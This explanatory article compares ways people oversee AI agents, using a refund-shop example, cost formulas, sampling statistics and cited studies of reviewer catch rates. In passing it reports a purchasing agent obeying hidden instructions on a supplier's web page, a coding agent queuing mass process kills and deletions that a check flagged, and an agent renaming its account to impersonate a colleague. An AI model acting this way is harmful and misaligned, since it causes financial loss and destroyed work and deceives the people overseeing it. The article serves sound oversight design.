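# Levels of human involvement in AI systems: after-the-fact review, approval gates, active steering and active learning

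## The four ways a person can be involved

In human oversight of AI, people check an automated system's results, approve its steps, watch it and take over, or teach it where it is unsure. Engineers worked on such oversight in the 1970s for underwater robots, and later for aircraft and weapons. It now matters to ordinary offices too, because software can send messages, change records and spend money without anyone typing the commands. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one person who monitors a system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene if necessary. The definition doesn't specify when the person looks, what is on the screen at that moment, or how much has already happened. Those details largely determine how much harm a mistake can do and how many hours the checking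 takes.

### Agents, actions and what people can undo

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running commands, sending messages or editing records. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) describes it as a model placed within a control loop, an interface, a record of the current state and a set of permissions. The model proposes a step, the surrounding software (the "harness") carries it out, and the result goes back to the model, which proposes the next step. Approval gates, logs and stop buttons are part of the harness, so an organisation can change how its people are involved without changing the model.

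Here, an action is one step by the system that can change something outside it, such as paying out money but not looking up an order. An action is reversible if someone can fully undo its effects at a known cost.

Suppose an online shop uses an agent to handle refund requests, and a customer writes that a pair of $80 headphones never arrived. The agent reads the order, the carrier's tracking record and the refund policy. It then credits $80 to the customer's account with the shop, marks the parcel as lost in the stock records, and sends an email confirming the refund. But the agent overlooked a signature for the parcel in the tracking record, so the refund was a mistake. The three actions differ in how reversible they are. A clerk can correct the stock record in a minute and can cancel the credit until the customer spends it, but nobody can unsend the email.

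### One refund under four arrangements

In after-the-fact review, a person examines outputs or records after the system has acted. The clerk opens the week's refunds on Friday and finds the headphones among them, with the amount, the customer's message and the tracking record. She has more information than anyone had earlier, since she can also see what happened afterwards. She can fix the stock record, write to the customer, and rewrite the agent's instructions so that it checks for signatures. She can cancel the credit only if the customer hasn't spent it, and she can't recall the confirmation email. If the agent has overlooked signatures since Monday, it has made the same error on four days of similar claims.

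An approval gate is a point where the system stops until a person agrees to let it continue. Here the agent works out the refund and waits. The clerk sees the amount ($80), the customer, the reason (parcel not received) and whatever evidence the designers chose to display. No refund has been issued yet, so she can still refuse it, and often she can change it too. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe a widely used pattern in which a person can approve, edit or reject each proposed tool call. But if the signature is not on her screen, the clerk will probably miss it just as the agent did. The customer also has to wait for her, and approval fatigue (the decline in scrutiny as requests pile up) can make the gate less effective.

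Active steering means that a person follows the work as it happens and can interrupt, correct or take over. The clerk watches as the agent opens the order, opens the tracking and drafts the refund. If she notices that it has overlooked the signature, she pauses it, types a correction and lets it continue. The agent does not wait for her, so she may have only a few seconds between the tracking lookup and the payment. If she is late, she can only review this refund after the fact, like the Friday reviewer, but she can still intervene before the next one. Bengio and colleagues want operators to be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, with no way for the agent to tamper with those controls. Stopping and reversing need separate machinery, because a stop button prevents the next payment but does not undo the last one.

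In active learning, the system chooses which cases to ask a person about and changes its later behaviour based on the answers. The agent settles the claims it finds clear but is unsure about one, where someone signed for the parcel under a different surname. It holds that refund and asks the clerk what to do. She answers that the shop should pay only if the carrier cannot confirm the address. The system then applies her answer to later parcels signed for under a different surname, perhaps through retraining or a stored rule. Her answer takes a couple of minutes and changes this refund and many future ones. However, she sees only the cases the agent selects. The agent missed the signature on the headphones claim altogether, so it considers that claim clear and may never ask her about it.

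Some arrangements resemble active learning but don't qualify. An agent that asks a person about hard cases but doesn't learn from the answers has only an approval gate and a handover rule, which is a rule for which cases go to a person. If someone who reviews outputs after the fact feeds her corrections back into training, the system learns, but it isn't active learning because she or a sampling scheme, rather than the system, picked the cases.

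### In, on and out of the loop

Policy documents and product descriptions mostly use a different vocabulary, built on the "loop" in which a system senses, decides and acts. In a well-known version from the debate over robotic weapons, Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) calls a weapon human-in-the-loop if it can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. A human-on-the-loop weapon can do both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human-out-of-the-loop weapon can do both without any human input or interaction.

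In the shop, an approval gate puts the clerk in the loop, and active steering puts her on the loop. After-the-fact review doesn't clearly fit either category. When the clerk reviews refunds on Friday, she neither commands the refund agent nor overrides it, so the agent counts as out of the loop even if she reads every refund.

Business guidance also uses "out-of-the-loop" for systems that people still review. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, from Singapore's data protection authority (PDPC), reserves the term for systems with no human oversight over the execution of decisions. Its example is Grab, a ride-hailing company that makes more than 5,000 trip allocations a minute. No person could review each one, and a poor match rarely endangers anybody, so Grab chose an out-of-the-loop approach while continuously reviewing the model. The label fits the framework's definition,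 but a reader who doesn't know that definition will assume that nobody reviews the system at all.

Other groups define these terms differently. A 2019 EU expert group, quoted in *Human Agency and Oversight*, defined in-the-loop as the capability to intervene in every decision cycle, which it thought was often neither possible nor desirable. Its definition of on-the-loop covers monitoring the system and intervening during its design, so an engineer who sets a refund limit before launch is doing part of the on-the-loop work. That would not count as on-the-loop under the weapons definition. Machine-learning researchers often use "human in the loop" for people who label data or correct a model during training, which is closer to active learning than to approval. In human-factors research, which studies how people work with machines, "out of the loop" can describe a supervisor who has full authority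 to intervene but has lost track of what the machine is doing. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) attributes out-of-the-loop performance problems to not keeping operators involved.

Some of the confusion comes from where people draw the edge of the system. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) gives the example of an automated production line with a human inspector at the end. If the system is only the machines, the inspector is a separate overseer who fixes things afterwards, but if it includes the inspector, the same job makes them a human in the loop. A shop that uses an AI agent for refunds could disagree in the same way about a clerk who checks each evening's batch before the bank releases it. She reviews the agent's finished work, but she also gates the payment. For anyone worried about lost money, it is more useful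 to describe her as a gate, because the money has not left yet.

The labels also describe a person's formal authority, not whether they can use it. Human Rights Watch cites C-RAM, an American system that shoots down incoming rockets and mortar rounds, where by one account an operator has half a second to override the machine. Human Rights Watch classifies C-RAM and similar defence systems as automatic rather than fully autonomous. But its term "fully autonomous weapon" includes weapons that technically have a person on the loop, if supervision is so limited that the person is effectively out of the loop. The US Defense Department's directive uses different terminology, and its "autonomous weapon system" includes weapons under human supervision, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out.

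In 2017 the police in Durham, England, began using a tool that scored suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to EDPS they frequently followed the tool's recommendation. EDPS argues that where an operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the decision is in effect automated. To judge safety, it is therefore better to ask when the person acts, with what information, and what they can still change than to ask only whether a human is in the loop.

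### Ten levels, then four functions

Attempts to grade human involvement go back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a 188-page review of the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They set out ten levels of automation. The original table ran to three pages; later writers usually print a condensed version, along these lines:

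| Level | What the computer does | The refund agent at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing; the person does it all | The clerk handles the claim alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | Lists every remedy the policy allows |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Offers refund or replacement |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Recommends an $80 refund |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | Pays once the clerk agrees |
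| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Pays in ten minutes unless the clerk objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Pays and sends the clerk a record |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | Pays; the clerk can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | Pays; reports what it selects |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Pays; the clerk has no part |

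Level 5 is an approval gate. Level 7 makes after-the-fact review possible, though the review happens only if someone opens the record. Level 6 is an awkward and fairly common case in between, where the agent goes ahead unless the clerk objects, so it behaves like a level 7 agent when the clerk is away. Active steering is hard to place in the table because each row describes a single decision, and a steering clerk follows a whole series of them. The table leaves out active learning, since no row covers how a person's answer today affects later decisions.

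Sheridan remarked in 2000, with some surprise, that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. In the same year, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, proposed dividing automation into gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. A designer can set each of these separately, anywhere from fully manual to fully automatic. They proposed choosing the settings by considering first the effects on human performance, and then factors such as the automation's reliability and the consequences of its decisions and actions.

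This is an improvement for the refund case. Imagine two shops that both require a clerk's approval, so both sit at level 5. In one, the clerk opens the carrier's tracking record herself. In the other, the agent gathers and analyses the evidence, and the clerk reads its summary, "parcel not received". Deciding and acting are automated to the same degree in both shops. The single number doesn't show that only the clerk who opens the record has a good chance of finding the signature.

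### Why the arrangements do not form one scale

After-the-fact review, approval gates and active steering differ in when a person intervenes: after the action, before it, or while the work is under way. Active learning means that the system changes what it does next time. This can happen or not whenever the person intervenes, so the four arrangements don't form a single scale from least to most human involvement.

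Zhu and Cai also object to ranking agents on a single scale of autonomy. They separate how much authority an agent has, how long its goals and memory persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. Within authority, they distinguish agents that only recommend actions, agents that take reversible actions with approval, and agents that act directly. A less capable model with broad permissions over live bank accounts can need closer supervision than a more capable one working on a copy of the data.

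More involvement doesn't reliably take more hours, either. Suppose, with invented but plausible numbers, that the shop receives 400 refund requests a day. At half a minute each, approving them takes the clerk 200 minutes. Watching the agent through an eight-hour shift takes 480 minutes, even on days when she doesn't intervene. If the agent instead sends her 20 unclear cases and each takes three minutes, she spends an hour, and the agent should need to ask fewer such questions as it learns from her answers. That hour arguably gives her more influence over the agent's behavior than a day of clicking "approve". Parasuraman and colleagues observed that automation changes what people do and can bring new coordination demands, so the human's work is not simply the tasks the machine hasn't taken over.

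In practice organisations mix these arrangements. Bengio and colleagues list approval checkpoints, live monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight as tools to match to the risk and reversibility of each action. One of their examples is Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, which asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and declines some high-risk tasks. PDPC's framework gives the example of Suade Labs, which helps banks with regulatory reporting. It has a human in the loop for its compliance results and a human over the loop (the same as on the loop) for tuning the model.

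The refund shop might pay small claims automatically and review a sample on Fridays, hold large claims at an approval gate, have a clerk watch live for the first day after a policy change, and let the agent ask about odd signatures. These methods can support each other. The agent could also learn from a refusal at the gate. If someone draws the Friday sample at random, the clerk has a chance of finding the headphones claim, which the agent was too sure of to ask about.

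## How to estimate damage and human time

The refund shop needs two estimates to compare the many ways it can mix its arrangements. One is the damage before intervention, meaning the harm done between the first wrong action and the moment a person stops or reverses it. The other is human time, meaning the minutes people spend reviewing, watching, answering and repairing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The baseline is therefore the loss the agent would cause if nobody looked at its work.

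### Listing the actions

The estimate starts with a list of the agent's actions. Beside each one go its frequency, the harm if it is wrong, whether anyone can undo it, and the minutes a check takes. For the refund agent the list might look like this, with invented figures:

| Action | Times a day | Harm if wrong | Can the shop undo it? | Minutes to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit a customer's account | 300 | $80 | Until the customer spends it | 0.5 from the summary, 2 with the tracking record |
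| Mark a parcel as lost | 300 | $5 | Yes, in about a minute | 2 |
| Email the customer | 300 | $10 | No | 0.5 |
| Send more than $1,000 back to a card | 3 | $1,500 | Rarely | 5 |

The shop also needs to know how often each action goes wrong. It can get a rough rate by having someone carefully recheck a batch of past cases. Complaints are a poor substitute, because a customer who wrongly receives $80 seldom reports it.

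The harm column should include harm to outsiders. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent whose bad orders cause a rival supplier to lose sales, and could endanger workers if the part ordered matters for safety. Some harms have no obvious price. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a severity scale from 0 to 10 for a coding agent's actions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10. These scores can help sort the list, but they can't be used in multiplication because a 10 isn't necessarily ten times as bad as a 1.

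People may disagree about which actions are harmful. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) had a language model label 125 coding-agent actions while playing each of three reviewers. The "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 actions safe and the "cautious" one only 45. The reviewers were simulated, and Turan deliberately included many hard cases, but the gap is wide enough to justify running the estimate twice, with a strict count of harmful actions and a lenient one.

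The column on undoing is probably the hardest to fill in from documentation. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public papers, manuals and other documents about agents. Two gave a clear account of recovery, while 40 clearly described how the agent's tools work. Companies may well have recovery procedures that they don't publish. Still, the safest way to learn how long a reversal takes is to carry one out and time it.

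### Isolated errors and repeating faults

Some errors have nothing to do with each other. For these, the loss over a day or a month is:

> loss = harmful actions × harm from each × share not caught

The share of harmful actions not caught depends on what share reaches a reviewer and on the reviewer's catch rate, the share of those that she stops. If half the harmful actions reach her and she stops 80% of them, she catches 40% of all harmful actions and 60% get through. In after-the-fact review, an error counts as caught only if she finds it while she can still undo it.

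Other errors share a cause and keep coming until someone removes it. The purchasing agent in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* may spend up to 50,000 rupees per order. One morning it reads a supplier's web page containing hidden instructions to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. It obeys, pays 20% above the market price, and does so forty times before the monthly review. A clerk who misreads a page makes one bad order, whereas the agent repeats the mistake on every order that the page influences. For a fault like this, the loss is:

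> loss = harmful actions per hour × hours until stopped × harm from each

Each order overpays by at most about 8,300 rupees, so the loss for the month is up to 333,000 rupees. A weekly review would have cut that to roughly 83,000, even if reviewers were no better at spotting bad orders. The spending limit did not help much, because every order stayed under it.

"Hours until stopped" includes the time to notice the fault, work out what is wrong and shut the system off. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring detection delay, as well as the effects and costs that remain after the system is restored. Those remaining effects and costs belong in the harm from each action. The same paper cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems, 68% of which ran for at most ten steps before an intervention. A step limit caps the number of harmful actions, so it works even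 when the person responsible is away.

### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented except one catch rate. An agent takes 1,000 actions in a ten-hour day. Two of them are isolated errors, each causing $1,000 of irrecoverable damage. Without human involvement, the agent loses $2,000 a day. A minute of human time costs $1, which puts time and damage in the same unit.

| Arrangement | Human time a day | Loss a day | Time plus loss |
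|---|---|---|---|
| No oversight | None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Review a random 5% afterwards | 100 minutes | $2,000 until someone fixes the cause | $2,100 |
| Approve everything, perfect reviewer | 16.7 hours | $0 | $1,000 |
| Approve everything, 13.6% caught | 16.7 hours | $1,728 | $2,728 |
| Approve the riskiest 5% | 50 minutes | $560 | $610 |
| Watch four agents at once | 150 minutes per agent | $1,000 | $1,150 |
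| Answer 30 questions a day | 60 minutes | About $840, averaged over 30 days | About $900 |

The after-the-fact reviewer reads 50 actions at two minutes each. Each harmful action has a one-in-twenty chance of being in her sample, so on average she first sees one after ten days, when 20 have occurred and cost $20,000 in total. Her review reduces damage only if she recognises the error and then changes something, such as the agent's instructions, that makes another less likely.

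Approving every item at one minute each takes 1,000 minutes a day, which is the work of two full-time clerks plus a little overtime. A perfect reviewer would let no damage through. In an experiment by Anthropic, paid testers stopped 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate $1,728 of damage a day would still get through.

Holding only the riskiest 5% of requests means 50 approvals a day. If these 50 contain 80% of the harm and the reviewer, with far fewer requests to read, catches 90% of it, she stops 72% of the total, which leaves $560 of harm.

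In the steering row, one person watches four such agents for ten hours, or 150 minutes per agent, and stops half the harm. In the active-learning row, the agent asks 30 two-minute questions a day and learns from the answers, which halves its harm rate every ten days. The daily loss therefore falls from $2,000 to about $250 over thirty days. The losses total about $25,000, compared with $60,000 without oversight.

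A repeating fault would change the order of the table. Suppose an update makes the same agent get five actions an hour wrong, again at $1,000 each. Someone watching who notices within half an hour limits the loss to about $2,500. By the end of the day the loss is $50,000, but the day's 5% sample would contain two or three of the faulty actions, so the after-the-fact reviewer should find the fault on the first evening instead of after ten days. The gate on risky actions may not stop any of them if they look routine. Even the reviewer who catches 13.6% of faulty actions becomes useful, because on average she would approve about six before refusing one, and could then stop the agent. That assumes each faulty action gives her a fresh chance to notice. If she believes the same misleading summary every time, she may approve all fifty.

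### Which inputs change the ranking

The reviewer's catch rate matters most when every action needs approval. An average action in the example carries $2 of expected harm and costs $1 to check, so the reviewer has to catch at least half the harm for the gate to be worth its cost. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the gate is $728 a day worse than no oversight. Two cost formulas leave out harmful actions that a reviewer approves. Under the one in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, if errors don't spread, everything should be reviewed when the expected harm from an unreviewed action exceeds the cost of reviewing it, as it does here. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) adds up the cost of the steps an agent takes alone, the higher cost of steps that go to a person, and a penalty for errors in the steps nobody reviewed.

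The right catch rate is far from settled. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes a browser game in which players caught about two thirds of the threats. At that rate, requiring approval for everything would leave $667 of damage and cost $1,667 in all. That is less than the cost of doing nothing, but far more than the cost of the gate on the riskiest 5%.

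The selective gate depends instead on whether anyone can tell which actions are risky. If the "riskiest" 5% were no better than a random 5%, the gate would leave $1,910 of the $2,000. Once the selected actions contain less than half the harm, watching becomes cheaper. Agents with similar error rates can still differ in how well their risky actions can be identified. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records, and sent an audit to a clinician when the agent reported low confidence. Two of the systems were right 72.8% and 72.5% of the time without help. To reach a target of 76%, the first needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the second 29.6%. An organisation that chose between them on accuracy alone would have paid for a third more review. The study assumed a success rate for the clinicians rather than measuring it,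 but its method also reports the lowest clinician success rate at which an arrangement still meets its target. This break-even figure is usually easier to debate than a single guess.

More actions are worth checking when each harmful one costs more. If reviewers caught 90% under either arrangement, requiring approval for every action would become the cheaper gate once each harmful action cost more than about $2,600. But a person who reads 1,000 requests a day is unlikely to catch as large a share as one who reads 50. In a simulation by Turan, the reviewer is reliable for the first 25 reviews and then tires. Sending that reviewer every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 42% when 64% of actions were sent. Turan assumed the shape of this decline rather than measuring it in people, but an estimate that changes the number of requests should still change the catch rate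 as well.

Errors that feed into later actions also strengthen the case for checking. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a mathematical term for this effect. In one example, a single unreviewed action costs only 80% as much as a check, yet the best policy still reviews about 92% of actions. According to the book, nobody has estimated the size of the effect in a real deployment, so the example shows only its direction.

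The estimate for active learning depends most on how long the agent keeps improving. In the example, its daily loss falls below the selective gate's on about day 18, and its total loss since the start falls below the gate's on about day 50. If the improvement stops after the first halving, the agent keeps losing $1,000 a day and its total loss stays above the gate's.

### Waiting, switching attention and repair

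The minutes in the table cover only the checking, not the time work spends waiting at a gate. If each of the 50 risky actions spends 20 minutes in a queue, the waits add up to almost 17 hours, compared with 50 minutes of checking. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking how long requests have been queued, along with approvals per hour and the time a reviewer spends on each. Waiting may also reduce output. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, programmers who let an automated check replace most approval prompts ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes). Some of that gap may exist because busier programmers are keener to switch the prompts off.

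Questions and approvals also interrupt the reviewer's other work. Answering 30 questions at two minutes each takes an hour, but if she needs three more minutes each time to get back to what she was doing, the total is two and a half hours, the same as in the steering row. She can avoid this by answering them in batches, but the agent then waits longer.

Human time also includes repair. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) counts the full effort of redoing a task by hand when a check finds an error as part of using an AI system. The gate on the riskiest 5% stops about 1.4 harmful actions a day. If each takes half an hour to redo properly, repair adds 43 minutes to the 50 minutes of approvals. False alarms, which are harmless actions that are stopped or sent to a person, add delay and sometimes rework without preventing any loss.

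In some businesses, human oversight costs more than the AI itself. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* puts oversight at 70 to 75% of the variable running cost of an AI agent that handles customer service in banking. Tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for, make up 20 to 25%. Halving token prices would therefore save 10 to 12.5% of the variable cost, while halving oversight costs would save 35 to 37.5%. These percentages exclude cloud infrastructure and the staff who maintain the agent, which McKinsey counts as fixed costs.

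This is one consultancy's estimate for one kind of work, and McKinsey notes that tasks such as writing code use far more tokens. In October 2026, a McKinsey report on financial crime, covered in The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption*, repeated the estimate without a new measurement. The split may also be shifting. In November, Bautzer reported in *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* that banks' spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of their total labour costs, partly because agents run up charges by communicating with each other. Oversight could then become a smaller share of running costs without taking anyone less time. That share also does not show how much harm the reviewers prevent. The Tribune's account mentions checking samples instead of every output as one way to save, but warns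 that in regulated banking this is a decision about compliance and risk as well as efficiency.

### Where averages mislead

Two harmful actions a day at $1,000 each cost $730,000 a year, the same yearly average as one $7.3 million loss every ten years. The formulas give the same result for both, but a company that can absorb the small losses may not be able to absorb the large one. The large loss is also very hard to detect beforehand. A 30-day trial would have less than a 1% chance of including it, and a reviewer who samples 5% of actions would need 200 years on average to come across one.

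Single actions on that scale occur. Anthropic describes an internal session in which its own coding agent tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. An automated check flagged the commands before they ran. For actions like these, estimating the worst possible loss and whether the organisation could survive it makes more sense than multiplying the loss by a tiny, unknown probability. To account for such losses, Chatrath and colleagues add a limit on risk to their reliability target. The limit can cap the chance of a named severe event, or the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. Sometimes the law requires a person to make the decision, regardless of these estimates.

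Averages also underestimate the loss when reviewers are more likely to miss the worst errors. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about ways agents can fail, and the failures they rated as more severe were also the ones they considered harder to notice. These are users' impressions, not measured catch rates, but the effect on an estimate could be large. Suppose that one of the day's two harmful actions costs $100 and the other $1,900, and that the reviewer catches 90% of the small ones and 10% of the large. Her average catch rate is 50%, so the formula predicts a loss of $1,000, but the expected loss is actually $1,720. Calculating the loss separately for small, large and irreversible harms avoids this mistake.

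Irreversible actions may be rare enough to check one by one. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a model reviewed nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents and judged 0.8% of them irreversible. At that rate, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would need eight approvals a day. But almost half of those calls came from software engineering, and Anthropic warns that its averages can hide riskier deployments. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and the refund agent does that 300 times a day.

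## Reviewing work after it is done

To review an agent's finished work, a person needs a record the agent cannot alter, a way to choose which cases to read, and a standard to compare them with. When she finds a fault, she also needs a way to undo the damage and correct the cause.

How much harm a mistake does depends on whether the output is already in use when the clerk reads it. Suppose the refund agent writes its confirmation emails during the day and the shop holds them until she has read them. A mistake then only means rewriting an email, and if she is ill, the emails wait. This is an approval gate, like the one for the evening batch of payments. If the emails go out at once, a mistake does harm until she reaches it, and other work starts to rely on it. For example, the shop may reorder headphones because the stock record lists a delivered pair as lost.

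### Keeping a record the agent cannot alter

The agent's own summary is a poor basis for review, since an agent that overlooked a signature will leave it out of the summary too. The harness should write the record instead, in storage that the agent cannot edit or delete. Each entry should include the time, the customer's request, what the agent looked up, the exact action it took and the outside system's response. For stronger protection, the harness can add a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the previous entry to each new one, so that changing an old entry breaks the chain of hashes. A copy kept elsewhere guards against someone rewriting the whole chain.

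The record should also show which part of the software produced each output. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives an example from 58 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents directed by a coordinating agent. In 26 of the runs, a model provider's content filter stopped the coordinator, and the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. The people who had earlier labelled these failures mostly blamed a different agent.

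For the same paper, an AI model read 95 failed runs of several agent systems from beginning to end. The original error typically came early, at a median of 18% of the way through. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in most of those no agent acted on it. A reviewer who reads from the start therefore has a good chance of finding the evidence. But the model knew that every run had failed, while a clerk reading ordinary refunds doesn't know whether any of them went wrong.

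Some organisations have a legal duty to keep such records. Articles 12 to 14 of the EU's AI Act cover logging, transparency and human oversight of high-risk systems. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) classes an agent that screens job applicants as high-risk. The Act normally imposes lighter duties for a customer-service agent that processes refunds, unless the agent feeds into credit or insurance decisions. Data-protection law still covers the personal details in the orders it handles. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to start with an exhaustive inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This inventory can also serve as a list of what to log.

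### Choosing what to read

Reading everything leaves nothing unchecked, but 400 refund requests a day at two minutes each would take more than 13 hours. Reading a random sample takes less time, and simple formulas show how much it can reveal.

Suppose a share *p* of the agent's actions are faulty and the clerk picks *n* of them at random. Each pick has a chance of 1 − *p* of being sound, so the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Her chance of meeting at least one fault is therefore:

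> 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1% of actions are faulty, a reviewer who reads 100 of them has a 63% chance of encountering at least one faulty action. For a 95% chance, she needs to read 299, which takes about ten hours at two minutes each.

The formula also helps when she finds nothing wrong. If the fault rate is *p*, the probability that a sample of *n* cases contains no faults is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For small rates, this probability falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean refunds, the clerk can say with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below about 1%, which still allows for nearly four bad refunds a day.

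These results depend on how she picks the cases. If she always reads the first twenty of the morning, she will never see a fault that appears only when the carrier's website slows down in the afternoon. The rule of three also applies only to the period she sampled, so she has to restart the count whenever the model or the agent's instructions change. The formulas assume that the pool is much larger than the sample. In a small pool she needs fewer cases. For example, if exactly four of a day's 400 requests are faulty, 211 random picks give her a 95% chance of finding at least one.

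Random samples are good for estimating an ordinary fault rate. If 5 of 100 sampled refunds are wrong, the true rate is probably between about 2% and 11%. If 50 of 1,000 are wrong, the range narrows to roughly 4% to 6.5%. The precision depends mainly on how many cases the reviewer reads, so a company with a million refunds needs a sample of about the same size as one with ten thousand.

Random samples are much worse at catching rare disasters. If one action in 10,000 is disastrous, a random sample of 299 has about a 3% chance of including one. A 95% chance requires nearly 30,000 cases, which would take a thousand hours to review at two minutes each. Any disaster the reviewer finds has also already happened. It is more efficient to review the cases that could do the most harm separately. The shop sends about three refunds of more than $1,000 back to cards each day, and reading all of them takes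 15 minutes. A random 5% sample would include one of these refunds about once a week.

The shop can also flag cases for review, such as when the agent reports low confidence, the amount is unusual or a customer complains. Flags direct the clerk to cases that are more likely to be wrong, but they miss problems that nobody anticipated and claims that the agent is wrongly sure about, such as the one about the headphones. If the shop flags 20 of its 400 requests, 8 of those might be wrong, along with 2% of the other 380, or about 8 more. A clerk who reads only the flagged cases would find that 40% of them are wrong and may think the flags work very well, even though she never sees half the faults. If she regularly read a random sample of the unflagged cases, she would eventually find that the flags miss many faults.

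### Comparing the work with a standard

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer recognises every fault she reads. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) measured how often people recognise faults. The study gave 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python six short tasks to complete with a coding agent.

The agent wrote correct code on two of the tasks. On two others it introduced a silent defect, which broke one requirement but passed the automatic checks. On the last two it made a visible error, which failed the checks and was explained in a comment. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They could submit their work only after the checks passed, and the researchers had warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. In effect, they were reviewing output that was held back before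 use.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with results, or 39%. In 79% of the misses, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. A reviewer's confidence is therefore weak evidence that the work is sound. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. The longer time includes making the repair, so the difference doesn't prove that five more minutes of reading would have exposed the missed defects.

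Few of the misses happened because participants didn't bother to check. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic check, but it was often the wrong kind. In 23 cases they did only generic checks, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined a risk related to the requirements, and in 35 of those they obtained evidence that could reveal the defect. In five cases, the participant had that evidence but didn't recognise what it meant.

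One task was to compute a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not expose this error. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

A useful standard therefore specifies what evidence would reveal a fault. The refund clerk can answer a checklist question such as "Is this refund correct?" from the agent's summary, but to answer "Does the carrier's record show a signature?" she has to open the page that the agent misread.

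Resolution rates varied with both the reviewer and the defect. Beginners resolved 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Dissanayake and colleagues found no such link with experience using AI agents. Rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%, so the overall average of 39% is a poor guide to how often reviewers resolve any particular kind of mistake.

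Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round of the study and 18 of 35 in the second, after they had seen the results of their first three tasks. They checked about as often in both rounds, but in the second they were better at recognising a defect when the evidence showed one. Feedback may have helped, but practice may have too, and one participant said the results had made them suspect a trap in the questions.

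A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only 12 people contributed to the first figure and six to the second, and the researchers call the result suggestive. Overall, participants caught about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure as after one. If the brief effect is real, a clerk who has just found a bad refund should keep reading while she is alert.

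A reviewer who misses some faults needs a larger sample. If the clerk recognises only 39% of the faults she reads, she needs about 760 cases instead of 299 for a 95% chance of spotting a fault that affects 1% of actions. If she finds no faults in 300 cases, she can rule out only fault rates above about 2.5%. The 39% figure comes from short programming tasks with planted defects, which are quite different from refunds, so the shop would have to measure its own catch rate before relying on these numbers.

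### Undoing the damage and correcting the cause

Rollback means restoring an earlier saved state. It works well for things the shop controls completely, such as a stock record or an unsent draft. For other actions, the shop must compensate with a new one, such as sending a correction after a mistaken email.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state often isn't enough to recover from an error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* estimates that returning the agent to its state just before the error would have sufficed in 35 of the 95 failed runs. In 56, the restored agent would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again. The paper also describes an agent in a simulated software company that needed to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, a question. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for an answer. Restoring the agent's memory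 would have left the account under the wrong name.

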